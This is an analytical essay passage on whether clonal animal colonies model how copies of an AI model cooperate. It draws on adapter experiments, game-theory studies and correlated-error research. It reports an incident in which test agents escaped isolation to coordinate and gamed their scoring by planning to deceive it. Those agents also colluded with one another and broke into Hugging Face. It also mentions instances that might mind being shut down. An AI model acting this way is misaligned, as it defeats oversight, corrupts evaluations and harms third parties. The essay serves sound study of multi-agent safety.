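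Lu and colleagues looked for specialization by training a group of five agents, with two in each of two layers and one to give the final answer. They measured how much an adapter changed the model's next-token predictions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. On the kind of input it had received during training, an adapter from the first layer changed the predictions by 0.0374, and one from the second layer by 0.0045. Both adapters changed the predictions by less than 0.001 on inputs meant for other positions.

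The adapters had clearly become specific to their positions, but this does not prove that they had learned different jobs. Two adapters could learn the same skill and still respond most strongly to the kind of text they had trained on. The researchers also give examples of agents doing different things, including one where both first-layer agents miscalculated the mass of a salt solution and both second-layer agents corrected them. These examples are suggestive, but the researchers selected them from cases where the final answer was right.

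Swapping trained adapters between positions and measuring the loss of accuracy would be a more direct test. The researchers swapped adapters when they expanded a group from three agents to five, but they then continued training. The expanded group reached 46 percent on a navigation test with the adapters swapped, 48 percent with them in their original layers, and 41 percent when all the adapters started untrained. Further training could largely adapt what the adapters had learned to a new position.

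Developers can also leave every agent's weights unchanged and optimize only how the agents work together. Lu and colleagues describe earlier systems that do this by adjusting prompts, connections or an external controller. One of them, GPTSwarm, searches for better prompts and better links between agents. The agents remain exact copies, so any difference in their jobs comes from what they read and where their messages go.

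## Whether clonal colonies are a good model for collectives of AI copies

The resemblance between a genome and a set of weights suggests an argument about how copies of an AI model will behave:

1. Members of a clone take unequal and even fatal roles because natural selection credits the genome they all share.
2. Copies of an AI model share their weights in the same way.
3. Copies of an AI model will therefore accept unequal roles and cooperate with one another.

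Hamilton's rule supports the first statement, and the second is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them because it also assumes that sharing weights affects AI copies the same way sharing genes affects animals. Writers who have argued for similar conclusions have usually added other assumptions.

### Superorganisms and firms made of copies

The most developed version of this comparison concerns whole brain emulations, hypothetical programs that would imitate a person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He argues that such groups would outcompete emulations that care mainly about themselves.

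Superorganisms of emulations would get much of their advantage from deleting copies freely. An owner could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, run a fresh copy for each short task, and then delete it. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. A group could also train thousands of copies by different methods, copy the best performers to make the next generation, and delete the rest. Members of a superorganism would consent to this treatment, whereas a self-concerned emulation would try to escape it.

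Shulman suggests that some emulations might consent because they believe they survive as long as a similar copy does, and others because they value a cause above their own lives. He doesn't assume that being copies would be enough. Philosophers already disagree about the first belief. In a survey he cites, more than a third leaned toward the view that a person survives if their body is destroyed and an identical one is built elsewhere, and slightly fewer leaned toward the view that the person dies. Competition would then favor lineages whose members were willing. If wages fell to the cost of running an emulation, even a modest advantage could let one lineage price out the others.

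He also expects copies made from one saved state to diverge. They start with the same loyalties, but different experiences could change those loyalties, so a superorganism would replace each copy with a fresh one after a limited time. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent programs in general and compared the resulting groups to social insects.

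Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, argues that a company staffed entirely by AI could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that worked well together, and fill every management job with copies of its chief executive. Patel writes that it would have no principal-agent problem, the conflict that arises when employees pursue goals other than their employer's. He makes an exception for shareholders, who would know far less than the AIs running the company and could still be in conflict with them. He is only 25 percent sure that his picture is roughly right.

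Shulman explains how copies might come to share aims through selection among lineages and through testing saved states before copying them. Patel's claim depends more directly on the inference that copies have the same aims because they are copies.

### What credits a copy for helping

Clone-mates have the same genetic interests because those that breed pass on the genes they share with the rest. Similarity among the helpers would not be enough to align their interests with the breeder's. In Twyman and Gardner's colony model, for example, workers that were identical to one another would still pass on none of their genes if they were unrelated to the queen.

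A running AI instance normally has no descendants. When its context ends, the weights are the same as before. Only what the developers keep lasts, such as a version of the model that they deploy, train further or use to produce training data for its successor. A tendency to help other copies can spread if developers choose versions that have it or if training strengthens it.

Whether training strengthens cooperation among AI copies depends on how developers assign rewards. Suppose five copies work on separate tasks, and one can give up a reward of 1 to raise each of the others' rewards by 0.5. The helper loses 1 and the others gain 2 in total. Among exact clones, selection would favor this sacrifice. Among AI copies, training would favor it if developers rewarded each copy for the group's total, but not if they rewarded each copy only for its own task.

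| What developers reward or select | Credit for the act of helping | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy's own result | −1 | Copies help less often |
| The total result, credited to every copy | +1 | Copies help more often |
| The version of the model with the highest total | +1 | Developers keep a version that helps |

The copies have identical weights in every row. When each copy earns its own reward, the four recipients do better, but training credits their improvement to their own actions. A shared reward, like the one used to train the layered groups of adapters, corresponds more closely to relatedness than shared weights do.

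One reply is that developers can directly train a model to have cooperative goals, without anything like natural selection. There is some evidence that training has this much influence. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports a 48-fold range in cooperation among models that behaved similarly in competitive games. Four leading Anthropic models had cooperation rates between 69.0 and 71.5 percent, while OpenAI's two newest small models had rates between 1.5 and 6.3 percent. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. This doesn't show that either company aimed for these rates, or that the rates would carry over from simple games to long projects.

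The reply gives a good reason to think that copies could cooperate, but the reason is their training, and two different models with the same goals might cooperate just as well. Copies can also have goals that are worded the same but conflict in practice. If two copies with identical weights are each trying to make their own task succeed, and there is only enough computing time for one task, they have a reason to compete.

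### Cooperation between similar players

Copies might also cooperate because each expects the others to make the same choice. The standard test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player facing an exact copy might reason that the copy will make the same choice, so cooperating is best. Philosophers dispute this reasoning because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

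Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine language models how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 percent, and collected ten decisions from each model at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. At 100 percent similarity, six models always cooperated, while GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected, although Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

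Most of this cooperation seems to have been self-interested, because in their written reasoning the models regularly considered their own payoff but rarely the total for both players. Kundu and colleagues also cite a study in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason as it did, not on whether the two players were the same model.

The researchers propose a mathematical description in which *b* is the probability that, if one player changes its strategy, the other makes the same change. As an illustration, suppose each player receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that a lone defector receives 5 and a lone cooperator 0. A player that switches from mutual cooperation to defection can expect

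*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 5 = 5 − 4*b*

This is no better than 3 if *b* is at least 0.5, so fairly similar players can keep cooperating without caring about each other.

Cooperation is harder to guarantee in larger groups. Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how far a stable outcome can fall short of the best outcome in which everyone acts alike. When *n* players are all equally similar, the shortfall is at most 1 − *b*^(*n* − 1) of the range of possible payoffs. With *b* at 0.95, that limit is 5 percent for two players, 37 percent for ten and 99 percent for a hundred, which makes the guarantee practically worthless for a group of a hundred. In their experiments, cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players.

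Similarity also poorly explains unequal roles. It works when the players face the same choice, but a copy that must fail so that others can succeed faces a different choice from the copies that benefit. The copies might all agree to a sacrifice before learning which of them will make it, but a self-interested copy would have a reason to back out once it knew it had been chosen. For an exact clone-mate, selection favors the sacrifice even when the loser is known in advance, as long as the others gain enough. Different role prompts add a further difficulty, because Kundu and colleagues count two agents as exact copies only if they have the same instructions and underlying model.

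### Where a model draws the boundary of itself

A copy's self-interest depends on what the copy takes itself to be. According to *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, an essay written after AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, Douglas and colleagues found in *The Artificial Self* that language models can identify with their weights, a single running instance, the character they present or a whole family of models. This identification is unstable, and even a conversation about something unrelated can change it if the user has a particular theory of what an AI is. It also affects how models behave, including in decisions that matter for safety.

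In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models played a game in which players contribute tokens to a common pot. They contributed differently when told they were playing against themselves than when told only that they were playing against another AI agent.

These findings weaken the analogy with clones. An aphid's relatedness to its sisters doesn't change when another aphid treats it differently. But two instances with the same weights may have different ideas of what they stand to lose. One that identifies with the weights might not mind being shut down, while one that identifies with its current conversation might. Developers who want copies to cooperate may be able to use this flexibility to encourage a collective identity through the context.

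### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages. The evaluation organization METR investigated with help from Redwood Research, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

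About 95 percent of the attacking agents were copies of one internal research model, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Timing probably explains most of the gap between the figures of 700 and 1,200 better than differences in the identical copies' willingness to attack. Of the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90 percent quickly joined. Many of the others were probably not running at the right time. METR describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out, so copies could decide differently, but the overall participation rate is a poor measure of how often they did.

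The high rate among active agents is not good evidence of clone-like solidarity either. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the board had usually received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They were looking for a way to cheat, so they shared a problem as well as their weights. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about how the system scored their work, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The categories overlap, and METR used AI to sort the agents' reasons without checking the results in detail. Still, most seem to have had a reason to join that concerned their own task.

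Some agents did make real sacrifices by running experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but could give the others useful information. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and pressed some that believed they had already ruined their chance of passing. These agents resemble the old aphid soldiers near a gall's openings, whose deaths lose the colony little work. Selection for self-sacrifice isn't needed to explain the agents' behavior, because an agent that expects to fail anyway has little to lose. But at least one agent agreed while it still had a very large budget, after others urged it to go ahead.

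The agents also divided labor without a developer assigning the jobs. While it was active, one agent sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board. Others recruited volunteers or kept to particular parts of the work. METR warns that the AI tools it used for the analysis may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

*When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that the agents helped one another because they saw themselves as members of a "swarm". Some agents used that word for the group, and others may have adopted the identity after reading their messages, then spread it by writing similar ones. A reader of the essay proposed instead that agents helped others in the hope of getting help in return. But METR saw few explicit trades, and an agent whose run is about to end can't benefit from a returned favor, so reciprocity does not easily explain the largest sacrifices. A researcher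 also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain their behavior without any change of identity. METR did not investigate this possibility.

The essay recommends checking whether the agents' language became more collective over time, and whether agents that used such language also deferred more to the group. An experiment could also give copies a harmless task and the same information, but vary whether the messages they read say "the swarm" or "other agents".

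### Roles compared

The analogy holds for some roles better than for others.

| Group member | Can it leave the role? | What puts it in the role? | What does the group lose with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raider ant forager | Possibly, but nobody knows how easily | Small differences, experience and the colony's needs | A worker and its experience |
| *Copidosoma* soldier | No | Developing without germ cells | A defender, replaceable only while new embryos are forming |
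| *Tuberaphis styraci* soldier | Not after its first molt | Crowding and contact with other aphids | The work it would still have done |
| AI instance with a role prompt | Yes, if its instructions change | A developer or another agent | Any context that nobody saved |
| AI instance with an adapter | Yes, if developers change the adapter | Training | Any context that nobody saved |

Raider ants are the closest match, because their roles don't require different bodies. But no ant tells another to become a forager, whereas someone usually assigns an AI instance its job. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were in between, since some chose their own work and others accepted assignments from fellow agents.

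AI copies differ most from animals in how they are replaced. An aphid colony needs weeks to rebuild its soldiers, so it must have some before a predator arrives. Developers can start a copy as a security reviewer when they need one and stop it afterward, so they have less reason to keep copies in that role permanently. They can also save an experienced instance and copy it with everything in its context, as Shulman proposed for emulations. A raider ant's daughter has its mother's genome but has to gain its own experience of foraging.

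Losing an instance's context can still mean repeating a lot of work. If an instance has spent two days learning how a large program works, another copy will have to spend that time again unless the first leaves good notes. As their runs were ending, some agents in the incident passed on what they had learned.

### Shared blind spots

Copying a good worker also copies its weaknesses, which matters most when copies check one another's work. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of getting any given question wrong. If eleven copies answer independently, the majority will be wrong only about 1 percent of the time. Now suppose instead that the model fails 90 percent of the time on a fifth of the questions and 2.5 percent of the time on the rest. Its average error is still 20 percent, but the majority will be wrong about 20 percent of the time, because most of the copies will nearly always get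 the hard questions wrong.

Even different models make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If errors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, averaging *n* forecasts reduces the variance to

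ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*

of what it was for one forecast. With three forecasts and a correlation of 0.77, that is 85 percent, about as good as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts. The comparison with people may overstate the models' similarity, though, because some of the correlation can come from the questions. Two forecasters who both give an event a 60 percent chance will have identical errors whatever happens, even if they reached that figure in different ways.

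*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong, so shared correct answers don't count as agreement. Agreement was higher between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities improve, which is a concern if people rely on AI to check AI. Both studies compared different models. Exact copies have even more in common, so one would expect them to share at least as many blind spots.

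But copies don't share every mistake. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether a model's answers to different questions tend to be right or wrong together. Ali detected no such pattern within one model when the answers were drawn independently. The pattern appeared when all the questions in one pass through the test shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. This suggests varying the seeds and examples can make copies' mistakes more independent, though it would not help much with questions the model nearly always gets wrong.

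In the Hugging Face incident, many copies made the same mistake. The agents believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained their answers, and many worked on ways to deceive it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Shared weights may have contributed to this error, but the agents had also read the same description of the test and one another's messages.

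The agents did correct some of their other mistakes. When their working environments began to reset unexpectedly, some thought the cause was a lack of memory. Others reported resets when memory use was low, and the idea lost support. The agents that reported these resets had the same weights as most of their colleagues but had seen different evidence. A copy assigned to check another's work is therefore likely to be more useful if it can run a new test or consult a new source than if it only rereads the same material.
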